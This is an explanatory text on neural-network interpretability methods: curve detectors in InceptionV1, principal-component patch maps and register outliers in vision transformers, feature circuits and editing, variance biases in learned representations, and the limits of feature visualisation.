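Ten units in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1, are among the best-studied in any vision model. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) argue in *Curve Detectors* that each unit responds to curves at a particular orientation and that together they cover all orientations. They chose curves partly because artificial ones are easy to draw, so this is a favourable case. It still shows how much evidence a claim about a unit can need, and what each kind of evidence adds.

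*Feature visualisation* produced curves for every unit, even with a diversity term. This showed that curves cause the units to activate, and made it unlikely that the units respond equally strongly to something else. It couldn't rule out a second pattern that activates them weakly.

The researchers concentrated on one unit, number 379, and used dataset images to study its ordinary behaviour. The unit is active on 11 per cent of inputs, usually only weakly. Clear curves activated it most strongly, and curves that were too flat or slightly rotated activated it less. Curves facing another way produced the most negative values before the ReLU. Many of the top images were clocks, which might suggest that the unit detects clocks.

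Cammarata and colleagues used *attribution* to find out what in the clock images was activating the unit. The unit's value before the ReLU is a weighted sum of activations in the previous layer, so multiplying each activation by its weight gives its exact contribution. They visualised these contributions and found that the clocks' curved edges were activating the unit.

To quantify these impressions, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and opposing curves, without seeing the activations. High activations matched the labels well. Across the whole dataset, however, most of the images that activated the unit did so weakly, and many had no obvious curve.

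To judge whether those weak responses matter, the researchers multiplied each level of activation by how often it occurs. For example, if a unit outputs 10 on a tenth of images and 500 on a hundredth, the weak responses contribute 1 to its average and the strong ones contribute 5. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of unit 379's output.

Cammarata and colleagues attribute the remaining 45 per cent to labelling errors and noisy images. They point out that attribution pictures revealed faint curves in many of the images Cammarata had labelled as unrelated. This argument is somewhat circular. The pictures come from units in the previous layer that respond to lines and curves, so the pictures would tend to look curved whenever unit 379 was active.

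*Rotated images* showed that the ten units form a family. As the researchers rotated an image that activated one unit, that unit's activation fell and the next unit's rose.

With artificial curves, the researchers could vary one property at a time. Some simple drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its dataset average. The units still responded when the colour, brightness or radius changed, but barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations. Sharp angles activated the units less than curves did, and the response grew as the researchers rounded the corner. This helped to rule out the possibility that the units responded equally to any shape with the right orientation.

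Olah and colleagues used the weights to explain how the network builds its curve detectors. They found that each detector has positive weights from earlier curve detectors with a similar orientation at each point along the curve, and negative weights from those with the opposite orientation. Units that respond to circles and spirals then take input from the curve detectors.

In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata and colleagues tested whether this account was sufficient by setting the weights of an artificial network by hand, following the algorithm they had read from InceptionV1. Its units responded to artificial curves in much the same way as the originals across a range of radii and orientations. This is stronger evidence than more matching pictures, because a wrong account of the weights would probably have produced units that behaved differently.

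Cammarata and colleagues expected the study to take a week, but it took months. They write that they understood the basics at first glance from the generated images and top dataset examples. For these units, the quick tools gave the right idea, and the later work mainly tested it and added detail.

The ten curve detectors leave two sizeable gaps in the range of orientations. Cammarata and colleagues noted that units responding to two separate orientations help to fill them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found additional curve detectors in the gaps. These weren't single units, so looking only at units had missed them, even in a layer that people had studied for months. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic units into simpler features.

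### Colouring patches by principal component

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each one into an embedding. Its attention layers then pass information between patches. DINOv2 uses 14-pixel patches, so it turns a 224 by 224 pixel image into a 16 by 16 grid of 256 embeddings.

With every patch as a data point, principal component analysis gives each one a score *s* on each of the first three components. Rescaling the scores by

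*colour = 255 × (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min)*

gives three numbers from 0 to 255, which become the patch's red, green and blue values. A patch with the highest score on the first component and the lowest on the other two is pure red. Patches with similar colours lie close together along these three directions.

The DINOv2 paper fits the components to patches from several related images at once. It removes the background with a threshold on the first component, then runs a second analysis on the remaining patches and colours them by the new components. The same part of an object tends to have the same colour in different images, despite changes in pose and style. DINOv2 was trained without labels, so its training data did not mark the parts of objects.

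These maps are easy to overinterpret. They show that patches from corresponding parts have similar embeddings, but not that the network has a separate feature for legs or that any output depends on one. The colours have no inherent meaning, since the sign of a component is arbitrary, and colours from separate analyses of two images aren't comparable. Rescaling also makes the third component look as vivid as the first, even if it explains a tenth as much variance, so the explained variances should appear next to the map.

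A smooth change of colour across an image may reflect position rather than content. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* found features that activate in particular rows, columns or places whatever the image shows. A simple check is to mirror the image and reuse the same components. Colours that reflect position will stay where they were instead of moving with the object.

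Outlier patches can ruin a map. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that in large transformers such as DINOv2, about 2 per cent of patches have embeddings roughly ten times as long as the rest. These patches mostly occur in plain areas of background. Their embeddings contain less information about the patch itself than ordinary embeddings do, and more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses uninformative patches to store this global information.

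A rough calculation shows how outliers affect the components. Suppose the ordinary patches have a total variance of 1, and the other 2 per cent of patches all lie 10 units from the ordinary patches' mean in the same direction. The outliers add 0.02 × 0.98 × 10² = 1.96 to the variance, and the ordinary patches contribute 0.98. The first component therefore points towards the outliers, which account for two thirds of the total variance. If the ordinary patches range from −1 to 1 along this component, rescaling squeezes them into the bottom 18 per cent of the colour range, so the object nearly disappears in that colour channel and a few specks of background stand out.

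Darcet and colleagues removed the outliers from the patches by training the network with a few extra embeddings, called *registers*, which don't belong to any patch and which the network discards at the end. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues avoided the retraining in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025). They traced the outliers to a small number of units and moved those units' large activations to an extra, untrained embedding while the network runs.

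DINOv3 also has registers, but long training caused a separate problem by making its patch embeddings less sharp locally. DINOv3 counters this with Gram anchoring, which keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the network.

For a model without registers, one should plot the lengths of the patch embeddings to find outliers before computing principal components. Leaving out the outliers makes the rest of the map readable, but it can't restore the local image information those patches have lost.

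### Showing patches instead of images

The small size of a patch also affects how to present top dataset examples. Researchers usually show the whole images that activate a feature most. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* found this uninformative in early layers, where a feature may activate on a single patch and the whole images give almost no hint of what they have in common. The paper also showed the top patches, and features that had seemed meaningless then showed a consistent pattern.

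One feature in the earliest layer, for instance, responds to an L-shaped corner only if the corner fits entirely within one patch. Whole photographs would not have revealed this. For features in later layers, the paper added the class of the image, since these features often respond to whole objects.

The researchers labelled 200 features per layer, about 6,600 in all. Colours and lines were common in the early layers, and objects in the later ones. The middle layers were the hardest to interpret, with features for things like vanishing points or the narrow space between two objects. The second layer of the transformer trained on labels also contained curve detectors that together covered all angles, which supports the idea that very different architectures learn some of the same properties. The researchers didn't use optimised images, citing earlier studies in which these were less helpful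 than real examples, especially for transformers.

They then connected the features into the *residual replacement model*, which describes how features in one layer contribute to features in the next. It estimates the importance of the connection from an earlier feature *u* to a later feature *d* as

*I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u − u′)*

where *m* is the logit of the chosen class minus the average logit, and *u′* is the median activation of *u*. The product approximates how much of the output is due to *u* acting through *d*. Starting at the last layer and working backwards, the method keeps the *k* features with the most important connections to those already chosen. For an image of a Granny Smith apple, the resulting circuit starts with features for green, adds round shapes and then round fruit, and ends with a feature specific to Granny Smiths.

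To test such circuits, the researchers ran the network with only the chosen features active and measured how much of *m* remained. They called this faithfulness and averaged it over circuits of different sizes. The table gives the averages for 1,500 ImageNet images.

| Contents of the circuit | Transformer trained on labels | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
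| Units chosen by the method | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Features chosen by the method | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

The gap between units and features is large, so autoencoder features seem to be better building blocks as well as producing better pictures. Another of the paper's measures is less convincing, because removing random features destroyed 78 to 90 per cent of *m*, compared with more than 99 per cent for the chosen features. The circuits also average each feature over all patches and skip the attention steps, so they can show that green and roundness lead to "Granny Smith", but not how the network combines evidence from different parts of the image.

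The circuits helped find misleading cues. In the circuit for "freight car", one of the three most important features in a late layer responded to graffiti. The researchers suppressed a feature of this kind in each of seven ImageNet classes. They measured how well the network separated images of the real object from images with only the misleading cue, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while overall accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points. A method that analyses all the training images of a class reached 0.917. Earlier research had already identified the misleading cues in these classes, so the experiment doesn't show how reliably the circuits would expose an unknown one.

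### From a picture to an edited network

*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) starts by generating images of autoencoder features and ends by permanently changing the model's weights. The main experiment uses a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on Imagenette, which has ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. The autoencoder takes the 512 activations just before the logits. It has no TopK step or ReLU, so each feature is a fixed direction in the embedding space plus a constant, and visualising it is the same as maximising *d · h*. A penalty on the sum of the absolute feature activations pushes most of them towards zero. Its aim is similar to that of varimax, which also looks for axes on which most scores are small.

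Flovik optimised images with a smoothness penalty and random shifts, rotations and changes of scale. For the feature most active on golf balls, an image of noise turned first into circles, then into objects with a golf ball's dimpled texture. Heat maps on real photographs showed which regions activated each feature.

To suppress a feature, SALVE changes the weight from unit *j* to the logit of class *i*:

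*w′ᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ × max(0, 1 − α|cⱼ|)*

Here *cⱼ* is the feature's weight on unit *j*, and *α* sets the strength of the edit. With *α* = 2, a unit with *cⱼ* = 0.3 keeps 40 per cent of its influence, and one with *cⱼ* = 0.5 loses all of it. Suppressing the "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and left accuracy on the other nine classes almost unchanged. The same kind of edit worked on a vision transformer.

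This confirms that the units in that direction matter for recognising churches, but it shows less about how the network recognises them. Neural collapse tends to group the images of each class into a tight cluster in the last layer before the logits, so any reasonable method should find about one direction per class. Comparing the autoencoder's features with the ten class averages would show whether the autoencoder finds anything more in that layer. The edit also weakens whole units, so it can affect images on which the feature is inactive.

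A feature shared between classes was more informative. Its top images were churches and old, column-shaped petrol pumps, which suggested it responds to towers. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, probably because the network can also use other evidence for churches, such as steeples and stained glass. Suppressing the feature also slightly raised accuracy on chain saws, a side effect nobody would have predicted from pictures of the feature.

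Flovik trained ten autoencoders from different random starting points. They learned different sets of features, but suppressing the main church feature had nearly the same effect each time. Each set is therefore one of several possible descriptions of the layer.

Separating the features was harder on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One feature responded to babies, boys and girls, and strong edits did more damage to other classes. Steering the activations along the same feature while the network ran gave similar results, so Flovik attributed the problem to the autoencoder rather than the editing method. Flovik suggests trying TopK and other newer autoencoders next.

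## Why the largest components can miss what the network uses

A plot of the top two components leaves out every direction along which the embeddings vary less. Inferring how a network works from such a plot assumes that the directions with the most variance matter most to the output. The assumption held in the digit classifier, where two components explained about 90 per cent of the variance and led to a rule that reproduces nearly all the answers. It failed in the six-image example, where the larger component had no effect on the logit difference. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Representation biases* that many other common analyses also treat variance as a stand-in for importance.

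The directions with the most variance don't necessarily affect a network's output the most. Just before the logits, a large output weight can make up for a small change in activation. Suppose one property moves the embedding by 3 along a direction with an output weight of 1, and another moves it by 0.3 along a direction with a weight of 10. Each changes the logit by 3. But if each property is present in half of the images, the first contributes a hundred times as much variance, because variance is proportional to the square of the distance. It takes an experiment to find out whether training produces imbalances like this.

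### Two features that one network computes equally well

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small fully connected network to answer two separate yes-or-no questions about lists of zeros and ones. The answer to the easy question was the value of one input bit, *A*. The answer to the hard question was the parity of four other bits, meaning whether their sum is odd:

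*easy = A*

*hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2*

Parity is hard because changing any one of the four bits reverses the answer. For example, the bits 1, 0, 1, 1 have parity 1, but changing the last bit to 0 makes the parity 0. The other inputs were random noise. In the main runs, the easy bit appeared in four input positions to match the four bits of the hard feature, but results were similar with a single copy.

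The two features were independent, and each determined one output, so neither mattered more to the task. The network had four hidden layers, the last with 64 units. After training, it computed both outputs perfectly on new lists.

The researchers then measured the share of the last hidden layer's total variance that each feature explained, using linear regression to predict every unit's activation from the feature's value. The easy feature explained over 50 per cent and the hard feature only about 5 per cent. Because variance is measured in squared distance, a tenfold gap in variance is only about a threefold gap in distance. If each feature lay along a single direction, the hard feature would need output weights about three times as large to affect its logit as much as the easy feature affects its own.

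On the top two components, the inputs formed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and the hard feature made no visible difference. Someone who saw only this plot might conclude that the network just copies one input bit. The hard feature appeared on the third component. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks with two, three or four easy features, it moved to the fourth, fifth or sixth. They also tried t-SNE, a nonlinear method designed to keep neighbouring points together. With one easy feature, t-SNE showed the hard feature more clearly than PCA did, but with four, the hard feature was difficult to spot with t-SNE too.

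They also reran the rest of the network on the top *k* components alone. With two components, the network still answered the easy question perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard question stayed at chance until they kept at least four. This doesn't quite match the plots, where the third component already separated the hard feature. The two results may come from different trained networks, or the output may depend on a signal spread over more than one component. Removing the top components and keeping the rest reduced accuracy on the easy question first.

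An intervention confirmed that the network uses the low-variance direction. For each feature, the researchers used their regression to predict the embedding with the feature present and with it absent, then took the difference. Adding or subtracting a multiple of this difference could reverse the network's answer about that feature on every test input. The network's answer about the other feature stayed the same, except when the researchers made an extremely large change along the hard feature's direction. Reversing answers about the hard feature took a smaller change than reversing answers about the easy one.

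The same problem affects single units. Most units responded to the easy feature, and even those that carried information about the hard feature tended to vary more with the easy one. Describing each unit by its strongest response would therefore tend to miss parity.

In this network, colouring the plot by the answer to the hard question would have immediately shown that the largest components did not capture it, because both clusters would have had mixed colours. Such an omission is harder to notice when a single output depends on several features. If a classifier relies on an easy cue for most images and a subtler one for the rest, the colours separate well, and the few misplaced points look like noise.

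### Where the imbalance comes from

This happens partly because the network learns the easy feature first. Lampinen and colleagues could read the easy feature from the last hidden layer of an untrained network with at least 98 per cent accuracy. Once training began, the network learned to report this feature almost immediately, but the variance the feature explained kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was getting better at the hard feature. Training on the hard feature first reduced the difference in variance explained, but the easy feature still explained more.

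The rest of the explanation is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, it can compute the parity of two bits by checking that at least one bit is 1 but not both, or by checking separately whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is 1. These methods produce different intermediate results, which may account for much of the layer's variance. A regression on parity alone doesn't capture that variance.

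To include intermediate results, the researchers gave each of the 16 patterns of the four bits its own label and measured the variance that all the labels explained together. Any function of the four bits is a weighted sum of these labels, so the measure includes every intermediate result that depends only on those bits. The easy feature still explained much more variance when the network had learned both features at once. The gap disappeared when the network had learned the hard feature first, and in some cases the hard feature's patterns explained slightly more. Learning order and the number of possible methods therefore together account for most of the imbalance, but neither does alone.

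Features present in 10 per cent of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50 per cent. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the network learns common features earlier. Some of the effect is arithmetic, since a yes-or-no property present in a fraction *p* of the inputs has variance *p(1 − p)*. That is 0.25 for the common feature and 0.09 for the rare one, even if both move the embedding equally far.

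### Image networks

The same researchers also generated images of objects in ten colours, ten textures and ten shapes, and trained convolutional networks to classify all three properties. In plain convolutional networks, colour explained by far the most variance in the final pooling layer, but its lead was smaller in the layer just before the logits. This fits the pattern from the bit lists, because a single pixel of the object is enough to identify its colour.

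In ResNets, by contrast, shape explained the most variance, although they too learned colour first and shape last. ResNets have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that these may favour properties that depend on a large area of the image. However, residual connections had no such effect in their fully connected networks.

In another task, each image had three objects. The networks classified one of them and judged whether the other two matched in colour, texture and shape. Both architectures represented the single object's properties more strongly than whether the other two matched. They also represented its colour and texture more strongly than its shape. Follow-up tests suggested that the extra objects were the main reason the ResNets no longer favoured shape.

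The direction of the imbalance can depend on the architecture and even on what else is in the picture, so it would be a mistake to correct a component plot by assuming that the simplest property always dominates. In both image tasks, the differences were weaker in the layer just before the logits than in the pooling layer, which is another reason to examine that layer first.

These were small networks trained on artificial data, and the results varied with the training method. When trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and some common optimisers, the fully connected networks slightly favoured the hard feature. The evidence for the variance assumption is mixed in a more realistic setting. Lampinen and colleagues cite work by Thomas Fel and others on ResNets trained on ImageNet, which found that simpler features tended to be learned earlier and to matter more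 to the network's decisions. Complex features still played a part, so a plot dominated by simple features might describe most decisions fairly well but be incomplete.

### Components fitted to one kind of input

A reduced network can match the original on ordinary inputs and fail on unusual ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) showed this with small language models in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The task was to predict the closing bracket when its opening partner was at least ten positions back.

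The transformer uses attention to find that partner. Each position has a query vector and a key vector, and the dot products between one position's query and the other positions' keys determine where that position takes information from. The researchers collected the second layer's queries and keys for 1,000 training strings and used singular value decomposition to calculate their leading directions. They then reran the model with every query and key projected onto the first *k* directions.

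The model reduced to four directions gave almost exactly the same answers as the original on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On strings with unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the reduced model often gave different answers. Both did worse on strings nested more than ten deep. The original closed about 75 per cent of these brackets correctly, and a version with eight directions did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

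The researchers' analysis suggested that the leading directions captured coarse properties, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even. These properties were enough for familiar strings, but the original model relied on finer distinctions to handle new ones.

They found a similar gap in larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Reducing the queries and keys to fewer directions changed more predictions on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, although more deeply nested Java showed no clear gap. The gap was largest for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier. Reducing one attention head to 16 directions left 75 per cent of predictions for repeated names unchanged on Java, but as few as 61 per cent on the other languages.

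These experiments don't show how often the problem occurs in vision models, but it can occur in any network because the components are calculated from the covariance of a particular sample. Suppose a unit in an image classifier responds to snow, and every photograph in the sample shows a summer scene. The unit outputs 0 on every photograph, so its loading is zero on every component with nonzero variance. If we keep all those components, the reduced network matches the original exactly on the sample. But on a photograph of snow, the reduced network resets the unit to its sample average of 0 and loses whatever the unit would have contributed.

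Adding snowy photographs to the sample would give the unit some variance, though perhaps too little for it to appear in the leading components. Friedman and colleagues consider both explanations for the gaps they found, that the sample leaves out something relevant and that a feature is present but weakly represented. They also cite a related result by Sara Hooker and others, who compressed image classifiers by removing weights. The compressed classifiers got worse mostly on a subset of images that people also tend to find hard.

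### Waves and mixtures that the method creates

Phantom oscillations can appear even in the components of a random walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a point that takes *n* random steps in a space with many more than *n* dimensions. Its path has no preferred direction and no rhythm. They proved that, for a long walk, the score at step *t* on component *k* nevertheless follows a wave, and that the component's share of the variance depends only on its rank:

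*score ∝ cos(πkt/n)*

*share = 6/(π²k²)*

The first component therefore explains about 61 per cent of the variance and the second about 15 per cent, so the data look strongly two-dimensional. Their scores form a parabola when plotted against each other, because cos 2*θ* = 2cos²*θ* − 1, and this parabola is easy to mistake for a V. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the predicted curves.

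Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied plots of a network's weights during training, not embeddings. A layer with 200 units and 60,000 images in no particular order doesn't meet their conditions. The V in the digit classifier is unlikely to be an artefact of this kind, because its arms were straight and each had its own group of units. The risk is greater with ordered inputs, such as frames of a video or one digit rotated in small steps.

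M. Shinn showed in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) that smooth data can produce the same waves, as can signals that have the same shape but start at different times.

A ring of four positions is enough to see why. Give each position an independent random number of variance one, then replace each number with the sum of itself and its right-hand neighbour, divided by √2. Every position still has variance 1. Neighbours now have a covariance of ½ because they share one random number, and opposite positions have a covariance of 0. The rows of the covariance matrix are (1, ½, 0, ½) and its shifted copies. Its eigenvectors and eigenvalues are:

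| Component | Eigenvalue | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 | 2 | 50% |
| (1, 0, −1, 0)/√2 | 1 | 25% |
| (0, 1, 0, −1)/√2 | 1 | 25% |
| (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 | 0 | 0% |

The first component is constant, the next two are each a single wave around the ring, shifted relative to each other, and the last alternates as fast as possible. The components are waves even though the data are smoothed noise, and the slowest waves rank highest. This happens whenever the covariance between two positions depends only on the distance between them.

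That is roughly true of pixels in photographs. Dyer and Kording (2023) note in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's paper, that principal component analysis of images produces the waves of a Fourier transform. Smooth bands of colour in a vision transformer's patch map may likewise show only that neighbouring patches resemble each other. The raw-pixel control can test for this.

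Components must be perpendicular, which kept them from matching the dog breeds in the three-unit example. This requirement can also make equally strong features look unequal. Suppose two independent features each have variance 1, and their directions in a layer of two units are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The first component is (2, 1)/√5, proportional to the sum of the two directions, and the second is (1, −2)/√5, proportional to their difference. The first explains 80 per cent of the variance and the second explains 20 per cent.

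Now suppose the output depends only on the first feature. An output weight vector of (1, −0.75) does this, because its dot product is 1 with the first feature's direction and 0 with the second's. Each component then contributes half of the output's variance. Leaving out the second component, which looks minor in the plot, would therefore remove half of the signal the network uses and make it impossible to separate the two features.

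Dyer and Kording illustrate how little the components alone can reveal with three datasets that have identical principal components: a cloud of normally distributed points, a combination of several such clouds, and a line drawing of a dinosaur. They suggest less restrictive methods, such as independent component analysis, which doesn't require perpendicular directions, and non-negative matrix factorisation, which builds the data from parts that can only add up. The second suits activations after a ReLU, which are never negative. But flexible methods have artefacts of their own, and they mention that one method, designed to find rotations, can find them even where none exist.

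### Testing the components and finding better ones

Kitouni and colleagues asked whether the components of their nuclear physics networks were meaningful. They cited as evidence the performance that a few components preserved, and noted that the plots had more structure than phantom waves would produce. For example, the embeddings of even and odd proton numbers separated, whereas a slow wave would have placed consecutive numbers close together.

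Their plots also showed a spiral, which is more suspicious because waves on several components can form one. The best evidence that it wasn't just an artefact of ordered numbers is that it appeared when the networks learned to predict binding energy, the energy that holds a nucleus together, but not when they learned the other quantities. If ordered inputs were enough to cause the spiral, it should have appeared for those quantities too.

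Some of the researchers' most specific findings came from components that a two-dimensional plot would leave out. In the layer before the output, the fifth component had a staircase pattern that closely resembled a correction from nuclear shell theory, and the seventh resembled the effect of protons and neutrons forming pairs. The researchers compared many components with many terms from physics, so some matches could be due to chance, though chance is less likely to explain a staircase with steps in the right places.

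Keeping only the first *k* components is a test worth running on any layer, but Friedman and colleagues show that ordinary data can make it too easy to pass. For a digit classifier, one should repeat the test on inverted, thickened and shifted digits, and compare the reduced network's answers with the original's rather than comparing their accuracies. In the bracket experiments, a different simplification, which made each position attend to only one other, was slightly more accurate than the original network on deeply nested strings, even though it was a wrong account of how the original handled them.

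The reverse test, removing the first *k* components and keeping the others, is also useful. If many of the network's answers stay the same, it has useful information outside the plot. One can then plot the smaller components and colour the points by the network's output, allowing for the greater chance of a false match when there are many components.

The output weights offer a more direct way to choose directions in the last hidden layer. Lampinen and colleagues point out that all but two dimensions of this layer must be irrelevant to the behaviour of their two-output network, because each output depends on the embedding only through its dot product with that output's weights. Plotting the 64-unit embeddings by these two dot products would show the easy feature on one axis and the hard feature on the other, however little variance the hard feature has.

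In a network with two classes, only the logit-difference direction *w* affects the answer. A plot along it alone would hide the digit classifier's two arms, because both raise the logit difference. A good compromise is to put the logit difference on the vertical axis and remove its direction from each embedding:

*h′ = h − (w · h / w · w) w*

The horizontal axis is then the first principal component of *h′*. For the six images, this gives the original V. This method guarantees that the plot includes everything that affects the answer, while the other axis can show different routes to the same answer.

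With many classes, this requires choosing a pair, because an ImageNet classifier with 512 units before its 1,000 logits may have no direction that is irrelevant to all of them. A simpler option is to keep the ordinary components but rank them by their terms in the earlier formula for the variance of the logit difference. This ranking accounts for both variance and output weight. Lampinen and colleagues warn that ignoring variance altogether would give too much attention to directions that contain only noise. Earlier layers have no fixed *w*, so one has to remove each component in turn and rerun the network.

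Even this ranking can overlook a feature that decides only a few answers. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible, because interventions usually test only features that earlier analysis has already found. One practical way to look for missed features is to recalculate the ranking using only the images on which the reduced and original networks disagree. A component that was negligible across the whole dataset can rank higher on these images.

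## Why an optimised image can misdescribe a unit

Feature visualisation can mislead even when the optimisation works perfectly. The optimised image activates the unit strongly, but real images may activate it through different units in the earlier layers. The image also doesn't show what activates the unit moderately.

For example, suppose a unit's value is *h₁ + 3h₂*, where *h₁* comes from an earlier unit that responds to fur and *h₂* from one that responds to a fine checkerboard. Photographs of cats contain fur but no checkerboards, so they might give *h₁* = 5 and *h₂* = 0, for a value of 5. Optimisation that can produce any image will tend to favour the checkerboard, which has three times the weight, and might reach *h₁* = 0 and *h₂* = 4, for a value of 12. The resulting image would show the pattern that activates the unit most, but not the fur that makes it respond to cats.

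Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, devised a check for this problem and ran it on an ordinary trained network.

### A sanity check

They studied the class outputs of InceptionV1, because each of these units has a known target. The check has five steps:

1. Choose ten classes at random and generate ten images for each class output with the method from *Feature Visualization*.
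2. Run these images back through the network and record the activations in every layer. Do the same with real photographs, leaving out any that the network misclassifies.
3. In each layer, measure how similar two images' activations are with Spearman's rank correlation.
4. Average the correlations separately for three kinds of pair: two photographs of the same class (*r_same*), two photographs of different classes (*r_diff*), and a photograph and a generated image of the same class (*r_gen*).
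5. Rescale the result for the generated images:

*score = (r_gen − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)*

The score is 1 when the generated images resemble photographs of their class as closely as those photographs resemble each other, and 0 when they resemble those photographs no more than photographs of other classes do.

A rank correlation compares the order of the activations and ignores their size. If four units output (8, 5, 1, 0) for one cat and (6, 7, 2, 0) for another, only the top two change places, and the correlation is 0.8. A generated image with (80, 50, 10, 0) would have a correlation of 1 with the first cat, even though its activations are ten times as high. An image with (10, 40, 0, 20) would have a correlation of 0 with the first cat. Unusually high activations therefore don't lower an optimised image's correlation by themselves.

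The largest layer has 802,816 values, and comparing all the photographs would have taken about 1,800 years, so Geirhos and colleagues used a sample of pairs. The similarity score stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Some rise towards the end is unavoidable, because the optimisation was designed to increase the class output.

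### What a low score means

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how neural networks process natural images. A low score on the check is a reason for doubt, but it can have several causes.

Low scores in the earliest layers are the least worrying, because different low-level patterns can lead to the same high-level property. An ink drawing and a photograph of a cat have few colours or textures in common, yet both may activate a later unit that responds to cat faces. Geirhos and colleagues accept this, but point out that the scores should then be high in the middle layers, which *Feature Visualization* describes as responding to parts of objects. Their results in those layers are harder to explain.

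The position of a pattern also affects the score, because the correlation treats every position in a channel's map as a separate value. Two cat faces in different places can activate the same channel and still count as different. This lowers the correlation between photographs too, so *r_same* and *r_diff* may be close. If they are 0.12 and 0.10, a generated image with a correlation of 0.10 scores 0, although its correlation is only 0.02 lower than that of another photograph of the class. The researchers excluded layers where the gap was below 0.01, but would have kept a layer with a gap of 0.02. Averaging each channel over its map before comparing images would show whether they activate the same channels regardless of position.

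Photographs of a class also tend to share a background. If anglers' fingers appear in many fish photographs, a generated image that shows only a fish will resemble them less. Yet one of the main reasons to optimise an image is to separate what activates a unit from what merely accompanies it. Conversely, Geirhos and colleagues describe a unit that responds only to grass, in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic generated image of a cow on grass would resemble those photographs but wrongly suggest that the unit responds to cows.

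They therefore call the check necessary but not sufficient. The digit classifier suggests that it isn't strictly necessary either. The pictures for its left-arm units show an inverted "1", and they would probably score badly in the early layers compared with the "0"s that activate the same units, even though the pictures showed the template correctly and the "0"s were misleading.

The low scores could also reflect how unfamiliar the generated images are to the network. To test this, the researchers repeated the check with baselines from two other collections of photographs, including NINCO, which contains no ImageNet classes. In all but the last few layers, photographs of the same NINCO class resembled each other much more than the generated images resembled ImageNet photographs of their class. Unfamiliar objects are therefore not enough to explain the low scores, but unnatural colours and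 textures still could be, since NINCO consists of ordinary photographs. A more direct control would run the check on photographs altered to have the colours and frequencies of the generated images.

The evidence is strongest against reading a class image as a list of the parts the network finds in photographs. Eye-like shapes in the image for a cat class may not activate the same units as eyes in a photograph. The experiment covers only the class outputs of one network, and Geirhos and colleagues say other networks may give different results. Units near the input, such as the curve detectors, have fewer layers before them in which generated images and photographs could take different paths. For the curve detectors, simple drawings of curves also confirmed what the generated images had suggested.

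### What the extremes leave open

Geirhos and colleagues also studied a more general problem. Even if optimisation finds the images that activate a unit most and least, those images don't determine the unit's activation for all the images in between.

For example, *x²* and *√x* are both 0 at *x* = 0 and 1 at *x* = 1, and both rise in between. But at *x* = 0.3, *x²* is 0.09 and *√x* is about 0.55. Someone who knew only the two extremes couldn't tell which function they had, or even whether its value at 0.3 was closer to the minimum or the maximum.

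The theorem treats a unit as a function *f* from images to activations. It assumes that feature visualisation gives the image with the highest activation, the image with the lowest, and both values. From these, a person predicts the activation of any other image. Always guessing the value halfway between the extremes limits the error to

*(f_max − f_min) / 2*

For several broad classes of functions, Geirhos and colleagues prove that no method of prediction can guarantee a smaller error. Their proof uses a pair of functions that are easy to write down for a single input from 0 to 1:

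*f₁(x) = max(0, 2x − 1)*

*f₂(x) = min(1, 2x)*

Both functions have a minimum of 0 at *x* = 0 and a maximum of 1 at *x* = 1. At *x* = 0.5, the first is still 0 and the second is already 1, so any single prediction for that point is wrong by at least ½ for one of them. Both functions are also monotonic, made of straight pieces, and computable by a very small ReLU network, so knowing any of these facts about a unit doesn't improve the prediction.

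A convex function never rises above the straight line between two of its points. Convexity therefore rules out *√x* but allows both *x* and *x²*. At *x* = 0.6, these two functions equal 0.6, which is nearer the maximum, and 0.36, which is nearer the minimum. For convex functions, the error that the researchers prove unavoidable falls from half of the range to a quarter.

The table shows their main results. "No" means that there is no guarantee, although a prediction may still be correct for a particular unit.

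| What one knows about the function | Can one predict its value, at least approximately? | Can one tell whether the value is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| A neural network computes it, even one trained to minimise average error | No | No |
| It consists of straight (affine) pieces | No | No |
| It is monotonic | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| It can't change faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
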